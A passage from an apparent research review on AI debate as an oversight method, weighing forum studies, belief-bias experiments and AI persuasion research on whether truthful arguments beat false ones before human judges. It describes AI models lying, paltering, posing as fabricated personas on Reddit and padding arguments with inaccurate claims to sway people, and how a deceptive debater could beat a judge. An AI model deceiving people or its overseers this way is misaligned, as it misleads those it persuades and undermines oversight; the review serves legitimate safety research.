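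Tan and colleagues found no such improvement on ChangeMyView. Frequent challengers succeeded more often than occasional ones, but those with at least 16 attempts did no better in their later attempts than in their early ones, though they may have moved on to harder posts. Neither forum shows whether experienced debaters become more accurate, and neither picks winners in a way that requires accuracy.

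### Links, quotations and concessions

Links seem more likely to favour the truth, since a false claim should have fewer good sources. On ChangeMyView, winning replies contained more links than losing ones, even after Tan and colleagues cut both to equal length. On debate.org, however, the number of links did not distinguish winners from losers. The audience might explain the difference, because a poster defending a view may read a source more carefully than a passing voter. The method might also explain it, since only the ChangeMyView study compared arguments that shared a topic and much of their vocabulary.

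Neither study examined whether the linked pages supported the claims. A liar can link to a page that is irrelevant, unreliable or misdescribed, and a reader who doesn't open the link can't tell. Linking puts a liar at a disadvantage only when somebody opens the page. The association on ChangeMyView was strongest for links to commercial (.com) sites, perhaps only because those are the most common, so it isn't evidence that posters were rewarding careful sourcing.

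Having to use checkable quotations should be harder for a liar than for an honest debater, because the liar has to find a passage that appears to support something false. Forums offer almost no evidence on whether such quotations win. Tan and colleagues counted quotations because forum users often repeat the other person's words before answering them. Quoting did not help in opening replies, though winners quoted more over a whole exchange. On debate.org, the number of quotations made no difference. In an AI debate about a document, the rules could let the judge confirm automatically that a quoted passage is genuine. This would rule out invented quotations, but a liar could still quote a misleading passage and leave out the sentence after it, which the opponent would then have to supply.

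Writers on rhetoric have long recommended conceding a point before disagreeing, because it makes the speaker seem fair. Musi and colleagues tested this advice on pairs of winning and losing arguments from ChangeMyView. An expert went through about 1,000 uses of "but", "though", "however" and "while", looking for places where the writer granted something the other person had written. The expert found 99 such concessions in winning comments and 130 in losing ones. Losing comments used the four words more often overall (7,503 times against 5,536), which would explain the gap if the expert's sample had the same proportions. Crowd workers labelled two more samples. One showed no significant difference, and in the other, concessions were less common in winning comments.

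Musi and colleagues suspect that posters discount concessions on a forum whose rules already require courtesy. Their program found concessions in 49 percent of the Yahoo News comments labelled persuasive and 33 percent of the others. The program made many mistakes, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

A liar can say "You make a good point, but" without weakening their case. Conceding a fact that bears on the answer is riskier for the side defending a falsehood than for the honest side, because more of the facts count against it. A judge would have to tell real concessions from polite phrases, and Musi and colleagues did not sort concessions by how much they gave up.

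### Answering the other side's reasoning

Several studies suggest that winners address the other side's arguments. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* found that winners of the Intelligence Squared debates tended to pursue their opponents' points, while losers spent more of the discussion promoting their own. In a related study, Luu and colleagues identified the words most typical of each debater in a contest and counted the sentences that combined one of these words with a hedge, as in a request for evidence that "could" support the opponent's idea. Winners wrote more of these sentences, and counting the combination improved forecasts of the winner more than counting hedges or typical words separately.

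This is compatible with the finding that winning replies on ChangeMyView use different words from the original post, because a reply can address a point without repeating it. In the discussion of DNA tests, for example, the winning challenger answered the poster's general claim with a fact about mutation that the poster had not mentioned.

Jo and colleagues tried to identify which points are worth answering. Their Attentive Interaction Model reads the original post and a comment, and works in four steps:

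1. It gives each sentence of the post a weight, meant to reflect how likely the poster is to change their mind if someone addresses that sentence.
2. It compares every sentence of the post with every sentence of the comment.
3. It combines these comparisons, counting those that involve heavily weighted sentences for more.
4. It estimates the probability that the comment earns a delta.

The model learned its sentence weights from whether each comment won, without labels for which sentences were vulnerable. Jo and colleagues trained it on the seven topics where posters changed their minds most often and tested it on 7,356 comments, 509 of which had earned a delta. Its AUC was 0.720, compared with 0.709 for a simpler model that used only the words of the comment. Without the weights, its AUC fell to 0.695. On topics outside the training data, the advantage disappeared (0.694 against 0.696).

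They also asked an English speaker to read 30 posts, each with one successful and one unsuccessful comment, and mark the two sentences of the post that each comment addressed. The reader did not know which comments had been successful. On average, the model had given more weight to the sentences that the successful comments addressed. This supports the idea of targeting, but in most cases the model had simply learned to ignore punctuation, bullet points and off-topic sentences.

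One of their examples shows how a sentence can be vulnerable to challenge without being false. The poster thought the SAT, an American college admissions test, should not include trigonometry, and blamed a poor maths score for rejections by some colleges. One challenger pointed out that school geometry, which the poster was happy to see in the test, normally includes trigonometry. This exposed a real tension in the poster's reasoning but did not persuade the poster. The winning challenger replied that the score had not kept the poster out of college, only out of more selective ones that wanted more maths. That reply addressed the grievance behind the post, and a skilled liar could look for the same kind of opening.

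On both forums, asking questions tended to be associated with losing. Winners on debate.org asked fewer, and Jo and colleagues found that comments did worse when they put questions to the poster. A question takes little effort to ask and can shift the work to the other side without adding any evidence. In an AI debate, though, a pointed question may be the quickest way to expose a lie, so judges who dislike questions could be penalising the honest side.

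Specific rebuttals may favour the truth because they should be easier for an honest debater to make than for a liar, but no forum study has tested this. If a false conclusion follows strictly from its premises, at least one premise must be false. A looser argument for a false answer will usually leave out or misread something. An honest opponent can find the fault and point to it. A liar who attacks a sound argument has to invent a fault, and the honest side can reply by showing that the step holds. But honest advocates make mistakes, and a liar can attack a real error in a bad argument for a true answer. The liar's correction may be valid without showing that the answer is false.

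### Two predictions for AI debate

The first prediction is that length and apparent detail will win votes whether or not the answer is true. The evidence on length comes from two forums that choose winners differently, while the evidence on detail is thinner. Experimenters can test the prediction by holding the answer fixed and varying the length or apparent detail of the case for it. The prediction fails if judges reward the added material only when it supports the true answer. The effect should largely cancel out if both debaters pad their speeches equally, so it matters most when one debater is better at padding. A word limit would restrict length, but debaters could still invent details.

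The second is that direct engagement with the opponent's reasoning will help the side with the better evidence. It depends on the judge, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each debater makes one rebuttal. The judge accepts a genuine rebuttal with probability g and a bogus one with probability b, independently. If the judge accepts only one of the two, that debater wins, and otherwise the judge tosses a coin. Then

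**probability that the honest debater wins = 1/2 + (g − b)/2**

A judge who accepts 70 percent of genuine rebuttals and 40 percent of bogus ones picks the honest side 65 percent of the time. If the judge accepts both kinds equally often, rebuttals don't help the honest side, and if the judge accepts bogus ones more often, the honest debater usually loses. Engagement should therefore help most where judges can check the disputed step, for instance against a quoted passage, and should help less or even favor the liar where they have to go by how a rebuttal sounds.

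## Do people dig in when they meet opposing arguments?

Whether a judge accepts a rebuttal may depend on which side the judge already favours. People often blame failed arguments on entrenchment, which means holding to a belief, or holding it more strongly, after meeting arguments against it. The idea runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- Backfire: people move away from the evidence and end up surer of what they already believed.
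- Biased assimilation: people rate arguments higher when they agree with the conclusion, which is the belief bias that worried Irving and his co-authors.
- Partial updating: people move towards the evidence, but too little to change sides.

Backfire would be the worst of these for debate, because a stronger case for the true answer could lose the honest debater votes. If people update partially, enough evidence will change their minds. Biased assimilation can occur alongside either, since a reader may dislike an argument and still be persuaded by it.

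### Does opposing evidence backfire?

A well-known experiment on Twitter found a backfire effect. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random selection of them $11 to follow, for a month, an automated account that retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Participants did not know in advance what it would retweet.

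Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than they otherwise would have. Among the 53 who correctly answered every weekly question about the tweets, the estimated effect was 0.60 points. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could easily be due to chance.

This is weak evidence about judges in a debate, because the participants were scrolling through messages from political opponents and had not been asked to weigh a case. Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the shift, and they warn against concluding that opposing views increase polarisation in every setting. The cause might have been seeing more politics of any kind, or a dislike of political elites.

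Many earlier reports of backfire came from surveys that corrected a factual mistake, such as the belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bail and colleagues note that two later studies failed to replicate those findings. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) found no sign of backfire in three large survey experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, even under conditions where theory predicts it. In all three, people's views moved in the direction of the information they were given. A later note, *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020), British Journal of Political Science 50(4)*, corrects eight errors in the published article, none of which affects that result.

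Larger experiments on social media haven't shown a general backfire effect either. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that cut what 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third during the 2020 US presidential election. Those users saw more from the other side, but none of eight measures of their attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed detectably. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month experiment in which news from opposing outlets on Facebook reduced affective polarisation, or hostility towards the other political side.

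So backfire is probably an exception. An average can hide a few people who moved away from the evidence, but good evidence should usually help a debater.

### Judging arguments by their conclusions

The evidence for biased assimilation is much stronger. In a classic 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper asked people for their views on capital punishment and then showed them two studies, one suggesting that executions deter crime and one suggesting that they don't. *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation* (Bardolph and Coulson, 2017) says that supporters judged the study that found a deterrent effect to be the better one, while opponents preferred the other. After seeing both studies, both groups reported holding their original view more strongly.

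That experiment found both biased ratings and polarisation, but one can occur without the other. Bardolph and Coulson asked 124 students for their opinions on six issues, including animal testing and school uniforms. Each student then read six arguments on each of three issues. On one issue all six arguments supported a policy, on another all six opposed one, and on the third they were evenly split.

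The students rated arguments higher when they agreed with them, and those with the most extreme opinions showed the largest bias. But their opinions still moved towards the side the arguments supported. After reading a balanced set, they did not move on average and showed no sign of polarisation. Arguments that students rated highly tended to shift their opinions, whichever side they had started on. Students with strong convictions mostly kept their views, which fits partial updating better than backfire.

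In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann compared the size of this bias with the effect of the argument itself. Participants said how true they found eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and rated one argument about each. The good arguments offered statistics or causal explanations, while the bad ones restated their conclusion or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

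People could tell good arguments from bad ones, but in the first of three experiments described in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), agreeing with the conclusion affected ratings about three times as much as the argument's quality did. Stating their beliefs first might have prompted participants to use them, so in the next experiment half the participants rated the arguments before saying what they believed. The results were the same.

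The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. For each topic, the researchers wrote two versions with essentially the same sentences in a different order, one with a left-leaning conclusion and the other with a right-leaning one. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave a higher rating to the version whose conclusion matched their own politics.

Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, give more detailed figures from 152 people who did a similar task. Each extra point of agreement on a seven-point belief scale raised an argument's rating by about 0.325 points on a six-point scale. Moving from one end of the belief scale to the other takes six steps, so

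**largest effect of belief = 6 × 0.325 = 1.95 points**

The largest effect of argument quality was the 1.45-point gap between good arguments and appeals to authority. The gap between good arguments and self-contradictory ones was only 0.79 points, about the same as the effect of two and a half points of prior agreement.

These ratios depend on the materials. Worse arguments would have made quality look more important, and a narrower range of opinion would have made belief look less important. The more important result for debate is that quality made about as much difference to people who disagreed with an argument as to those who agreed with it. People who disagreed with a good argument rated it lower than people who agreed did, but they still preferred it to a bad one.

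The self-contradictory arguments also did surprisingly well, better than appeals to authority. One supported legal abortion but included, halfway through, the claim that abortion promotes the idea that human lives are disposable. No opponent pointed this out to participants. A debater would have every reason to, but the experiment can't show whether readers would then have lowered their ratings.

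The bias also appears outside the United States and in language models. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found it among 840 British adults who rated identical arguments about immigration. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a similar bias in language models, using a collection of 27,756 arguments. The models scored a bare assertion that matched their training higher than a well-made argument against it, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. The bias also appeared when they judged debates. Replacing a human judge with a weaker model therefore changes which prior beliefs affect the verdict, but doesn't stop such beliefs from affecting it.

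### Ideology and language on debate.org

To see how much prior beliefs affect actual votes, rather than ratings in an experiment, Durmus and Cardie tried to predict individual votes on debate.org. For political topics, they chose debates between a liberal and a conservative and looked at voters who identified as one or the other. One model used only whether the voter's ideology matched each debater's. Another used only features of the language, including signs of politeness, rhetorical questions, links and references to evidence.

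The model that used ideology correctly predicted which debater got more points from a voter 80.4 percent of the time. The model that used language was right 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for always guessing the more common winner. Adding language to ideology raised accuracy only to 81.8 percent.

Knowing a voter's ideology was more useful for predicting their vote than any analysis of the text alone could have been, even one more sophisticated than counting words. A model that uses only the text has to predict the same winner for every voter in a debate. Because voters often disagreed, even a perfect model of this kind could not have exceeded 75.35 percent accuracy.

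This still doesn't prove that voters misjudged the arguments. They could see the debaters' profiles, so some may have voted for a political ally without paying much attention to the debate. A debate between two copies of an AI model lacks that cue unless politics comes up in their arguments. Durmus and Cardie also picked debaters with opposing ideologies, which made ideology more likely to affect the votes.

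The results were different for people who were persuaded. In debates about religion, Durmus and Cardie looked only at atheist and Christian voters who had changed their stance, and tried to predict which debater had convinced them. Religion and language predicted this equally well. In *Persuasion of the Undecided*, Longpré, Durmus and Cardie (2019) then studied debates on all topics, separating voters who had started undecided from those who had switched sides. Language was the better predictor for both groups.

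| Study | Votes predicted | Always guessing the more common winner | Facts about the voter | Language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durmus and Cardie | Points in political debates | 50.9% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 81.8% |
| Durmus and Cardie | Points in debates on all topics | 51.8% | 74.0% | 56.9% | 75.2% |
| Durmus and Cardie | Changed minds in religious debates | 56.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
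| Durmus and Cardie | Changed minds in debates on all topics | 57.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 65.7% |
| Longpré and colleagues | Undecided voters who took a side | 57.4% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Longpré and colleagues | Voters who switched sides | 59.4% | 61.5% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

Facts about the voter dominate in the two rows that include people who never changed their minds. Prior beliefs may largely determine whether someone can be persuaded, while the debaters' words have more influence over those who can be. To explain the contrast with the earlier study, Longpré and colleagues instead suggest that ideology matters most on political and religious topics. The table can't distinguish between these explanations because the rows also differ in what counts as winning.

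People who call themselves undecided can still lean toward one side. Adding facts about the voter to the language model improved its accuracy by about two percentage points for undecided voters, compared with about half a point for those who switched sides. The most useful fact was how closely the voter's opinions on other issues matched each debater's. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) reports a compatible result, in which the differences a model inferred between members of a debate audience corresponded to the political affiliations on their profiles.

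Longpré and colleagues also suspect that undecided voters respond more to content and decided voters more to style. This is better treated as a hypothesis, because the differences that support it are small, often less than one percentage point. Their study can't show which group is easier to persuade because it left out everyone whose mind didn't change.

### Firm opinions and moral questions

*Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Lukin, Anand and colleagues, 2017) compared people with firm and less firm opinions. Online workers marked their view of an issue, such as the death penalty, on a slider. They then read either a balanced summary of both sides or a factual or emotional forum exchange, and marked their view again. Lukin and colleagues called people entrenched if their first mark was within half a point of either end of the slider, and neutral otherwise.

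Across 5,185 responses, neutral people's opinions changed by 0.51 points on average and entrenched people's by 0.43. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and "neutral" here includes many people with a clear opinion. The paper gives the slider's range as −5 to 5 in one place and 1 to 5 in another, so it is hard to tell how large either change was. Some of the change may not have been persuasion, because Bardolph and Coulson found that opinions drifted towards the middle even on issues their students had read nothing about.

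Balanced summaries changed opinions more than either kind of forum exchange, by 0.62 points for neutral people and 0.50 for entrenched people. This is mildly encouraging for debate, which also presents both sides, but professionals wrote the summaries and the exchanges were only fragments. The summaries also had no correct side, so the figures don't show whether anyone moved towards the truth.

Adding personality scores also helped predict who would change their mind after an emotional exchange, but hardly helped for balanced summaries. A debater who knew the judge's personality might therefore gain more from choosing an emotional appeal to suit them than from adjusting an even-handed explanation.

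In a 2018 study of ChangeMyView, Priniski and Horne tested whether people are most likely to dig in on moral questions. *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues, 2022) summarises their findings. Users offered factual evidence more often when they argued about social and moral issues. Evidence helped to change minds, but it was no more useful on those issues than on others.

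Petruzzellis and colleagues found that posters who gave a delta were more likely to join or leave certain political communities on Reddit over the following year. They were about 20 percent more likely to leave one for supporters of Donald Trump, for example. This is some evidence that a delta often reflects a real change of view rather than politeness. The argument may not have caused the move, though, since people whose politics were already shifting may have been readier both to give a delta and to leave.

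### Learning something and still choosing the wrong answer

In the simple model of a verdict, a strong prior belief could outweigh good evidence. That can happen even to a judge who reasons perfectly and follows Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief:

**new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence**

The strength of evidence for an answer is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the answer were true than if it were false. Suppose a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and then hears evidence for it with a strength of 3. The new odds are 3 to 4, a probability of about 0.43. The judge has moved towards the true answer but still votes for the false one, and the debater who argued for the false answer gets the reward.

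To change the vote of a judge who starts out giving the truth a 20 percent chance, the evidence must favour the truth by more than four to one. The threshold is nine to one for a judge who starts at 10 percent and nineteen to one for one who starts at 5 percent. Several weaker pieces of evidence can be enough if they are independent. For example, two pieces that each favour the truth by three to one would bring the first judge to 69 percent.

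With biased assimilation, the honest debater needs more evidence to win. If the judge gives evidence against their view only half its proper weight on the log-odds scale, each three-to-one piece counts as about 1.7 to one. Two pieces then bring the judge only to 43 percent, so the debater needs a third piece. A word limit or an impatient judge could end the debate before the debater presents it.

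Rating congenial arguments higher isn't always a mistake, however. Suppose the judge thinks a source is equally likely to be reliable or useless. A reliable source always names the true answer, and a useless one picks between the two answers at random. The judge should then expect the source to name the true answer 75 percent of the time and the false one 25 percent of the time, so whichever answer it names has three-to-one evidence in its favor.

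| Judge's starting confidence in the true answer | Confidence after hearing the source | Chance the judge now gives that the source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 29%, down from 50% |
| 80% | 92% | 62%, up from 50% |

Both judges follow Bayes' rule and move towards the truth, yet they disagree about how much to trust the source. Biased ratings alone therefore don't show that people are resisting evidence. This loss of trust could still hurt an honest debater, because a judge who trusts a debater less after one surprising truth may discount the next one too. Opening with points the judge already accepts might preserve some trust, though a dishonest debater can do the same.

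### Uncommitted and committed judges

The same arithmetic shows when a debate is likely to change a verdict. This table assumes that judges give evidence its full weight and vote for the answer they think is more likely.

| Starting confidence in the true answer | Vote before the debate | After three-to-one evidence | After five-to-one evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | False answer | 43%, still votes for the false answer | 56%, votes for the true answer |
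| 50% | Coin toss | 75%, votes for the true answer | 83%, votes for the true answer |
| 80% | True answer | 92%, votes for the true answer | 95%, votes for the true answer |

Suppose half of the committed judges start out giving the correct answer a 20 percent chance, and the other half give it an 80 percent chance. Three-to-one evidence for the correct answer leaves their accuracy at 50 percent but raises that of uncommitted judges from 50 to 100 percent. Five-to-one evidence raises both groups to 100 percent. But if all the committed judges start at 20 percent, five-to-one evidence helps them more than it helps uncommitted judges, because their accuracy rises from 0 to 100 percent.

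AI debate should therefore improve the verdicts of uncommitted judges more than those of committed ones, unless the evidence is overwhelming or nearly all the committed judges start out wrong. Experimenters can test this prediction by recording each judge's confidence before the debate and comparing the gains in accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.17 percent for judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 4.73 percent for sceptical ones, but the two groups may not have differed in how firmly they held their beliefs. The prediction would fail if judges who began with firm opinions, half of them right and half wrong, gained as much from moderate evidence as judges who began near 50 percent confidence.

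## When one AI argues alone, is truth more persuasive than falsehood?

An uncommitted judge will usually follow moderate evidence, but a well-made case for a false answer can look like moderate evidence too. Researchers can measure how much protection the truth gives by itself without staging a debate. One advocate argues for true claims with some people and for false claims with others, and the researchers compare how far each group moves. In the simple model of a verdict,

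**truth advantage = shift caused by the true case − shift caused by the false case**

with both shifts measured in log-odds. If the difference is near zero, an adviser does as much harm when wrong as good when right, and any gain from debate has to come from what the debaters do to each other's arguments.

### AI systems on ChangeMyView

OpenAI compared its models with the forum's users without posting anything there. According to the *o3 mini system card*, it collected posts and persuasive human replies, had models write their own replies, and asked people to rate each reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. A model's score was the chance that a random reply it wrote was rated higher than a random human reply. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored roughly 80 to 90 percent.

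The raters were onlookers, so the test did not show whether any poster would have changed their mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to find out by posting on the forum without telling its users. According to their draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), semi-automated accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content. Some replies drew only on the post. Others also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from the poster's history. A third group came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

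The researchers dropped posts that their authors or others later deleted, which left 478. Personalised replies earned a delta 18 percent of the time, generic ones 17 percent and those from the fine-tuned model 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for human replies. Even the generic replies did better than about 98 percent of the forum's regular commenters. The AI accounts usually replied within minutes, and early replies do better on this forum. The researchers say that adjusting for timing did not change the result, but it is harder to adjust for the loss of more than half of the posts.

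How the accounts argued matters more here than how often they persuaded people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the forum's moderators, who said the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Posters had no way to check these stories, and an honest advocate could not have told them. Nobody knows how many deltas depended on the stories, or whether the posters who changed their minds ended up with more accurate views.

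The moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university. Users had not consented, and the forum's rules banned AI-written comments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the moderators also objected to the researchers adding personalisation without further ethical review, and named OpenAI's offline test as a more ethical method. The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that they had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee, and that the principal investigator received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologised,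 promised not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, so probably nobody else can check the delta rates.

### Steering people towards right and wrong answers

Unlike the forum, a quiz has an answer key. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people answer ten two-choice questions each. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who was randomly assigned to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they promoted. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

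Participants sided with Claude 88.6 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7 percent when it argued for a wrong one. This gap overstates the advantage of truth, because people working alone already got 70.2 percent of the questions right, and many would have picked the right answer whatever Claude wrote. Comparing accuracy with and without a persuader corrects for most of this. The last two columns of the table convert the changes into odds, because a group that is already 70 percent accurate has less room to improve than to get worse.

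| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer | Odds of a right answer, when the persuader argues for it | Odds of a wrong answer, when the persuader argues for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | × 2.0 | × 1.9 |
| Human with a cash incentive | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | × 1.5 | × 1.4 |
| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up study) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | × 1.7 | × 2.2 |

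Claude's arguments doubled the odds of a right answer when it argued for the truth and nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer when it argued against it. In log-odds, the shifts are 0.69 and 0.65, a difference of about 0.03 in favor of truth. The accuracy figures have standard errors of two to three percentage points, so a modest advantage in either direction is possible. DeepSeek seems to have been better at misleading people than at informing them, although the follow-up replaced the forecasting questions with questions on finance and conspiracy theories.

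If a judge heard both of Claude's cases and the shifts simply added up, the judge's accuracy would be about 71 percent, almost exactly the same as that of people working alone. Averages over many people and questions need not describe any one judge, but the sum shows how little debate could achieve if each side only presented its own case.

Quiz takers became harder to mislead as they answered more questions. The share who followed Claude to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed it to a right answer barely changed. When someone stayed at least 80 percent confident in a correct answer that Claude was arguing against, their later compliance fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. They seem to have learned to distrust Claude after catching it in an error. But they had to know the answer already to catch the error, and a judge overseeing a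 more capable system often won't know it.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 try to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories fell by 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later (reviewed in Linch 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*). Because the model argued only against the theories, the experiment could not show whether it persuaded people by being right or just by being good at arguing.

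A follow-up by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false. The instructions allowed the model to lie, except where the table indicates otherwise.

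| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Claims rated false when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
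| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it moved people about equally far in both directions. The three newer models in the table differed in which direction worked better, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive. In the first two experiments, participants also rated the model that promoted the theory higher for argument strength and new information. These participants had started close to 50 percent belief, like the uncommitted judges whom debate should help most.

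Some results were more favourable to the truth. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Such large shifts matter less for a verdict than for a belief, since a judge who starts near 50 percent needs only a small push to vote either way. People were also more careful in public than in private. Arguing against a theory raised the share who would publish a post opposing it by 22 points, while the models best at promoting theories raised the share who would publish a supportive post by only about 9. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about their reputation when they share something that may be false. Judges who must sign their verdicts might take similar care, though the experiment did not test that.

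Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but no less effective at debunking them. In 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, it was still 64 percent as effective as it was without the accuracy instruction. It could mislead with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is known as paltering. A judge who checked each claim separately would find little wrong, but an opponent could supply the missing context, which is a reason to expect more from debate than from fact-checking alone.

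When instructed to promote the theories, GPT-5.2 mostly refused. It promoted them in only 21 percent of those conversations, and belief in them fell by 14 points on average. In a debate, experimenters could mistake a model's reluctance to defend a false answer for the persuasive power of truth.

After the first experiment, people who had heard the case for their theory were told that the model had misled them, and the model rebutted its false claims in another conversation. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. So people persuaded by a falsehood can still be swayed by a rebuttal. But learning that the model had misled them may have caused much of the drop, and a debate judge isn't told which side was lying.

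### More claims, accurate or not

If accuracy makes so little difference, these models must persuade in some other way. The largest study of the question, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, consistent with the small gap between personalised and generic replies in the Zurich experiment.

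The methods that raised persuasion also tended to lower accuracy. Asking one version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training produced about 22 claims per conversation, and roughly 30 percent of these were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, the share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and it was no more persuasive. Because the rise was so small, this is weak evidence that lying doesn't help. Most of the issues were policy questions without a recorded right answer, so the study measured the accuracy of the claims but not of the conclusions.

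Human experts can't keep up with that volume. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by only one point, which could be chance.

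The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The limit changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. But in a statistical comparison, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

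Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims they made accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive they were. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. The people they talked to seem to have been poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

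Liu and colleagues instead attributed Claude's success in the quiz to its use of words that express complete certainty, such as "totally". But in the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the humans did and still won, so confident language is probably not the main reason.

These results support the first prediction from the forums, that length and apparent detail win votes whether or not the answer is true. In a debate between two copies of a model, neither debater has the speed advantage that the AI had over the humans. But if people can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, the dishonest debater can match each of the honest debater's claims with a false one, and the honest debater has to use some of a limited word count on rebuttals.

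### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Truth could also gain an advantage because a model might argue worse for an answer it "believes" to be false, meaning one it would not normally give. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models 300 moral and other contentious questions, several times and in different wordings. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then argued for and against their usual answers in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, both in debates and as lone consultants.

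In both settings, models were more persuasive when they defended the answer they usually gave. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This support is indirect because the questions had no right answers, and being more persuasive when defending a belief favors the truth only if the belief is correct. The judge was also a language model. If it shared the debaters' opinions, as models trained on similar text may, its prior beliefs could explain part of the result.

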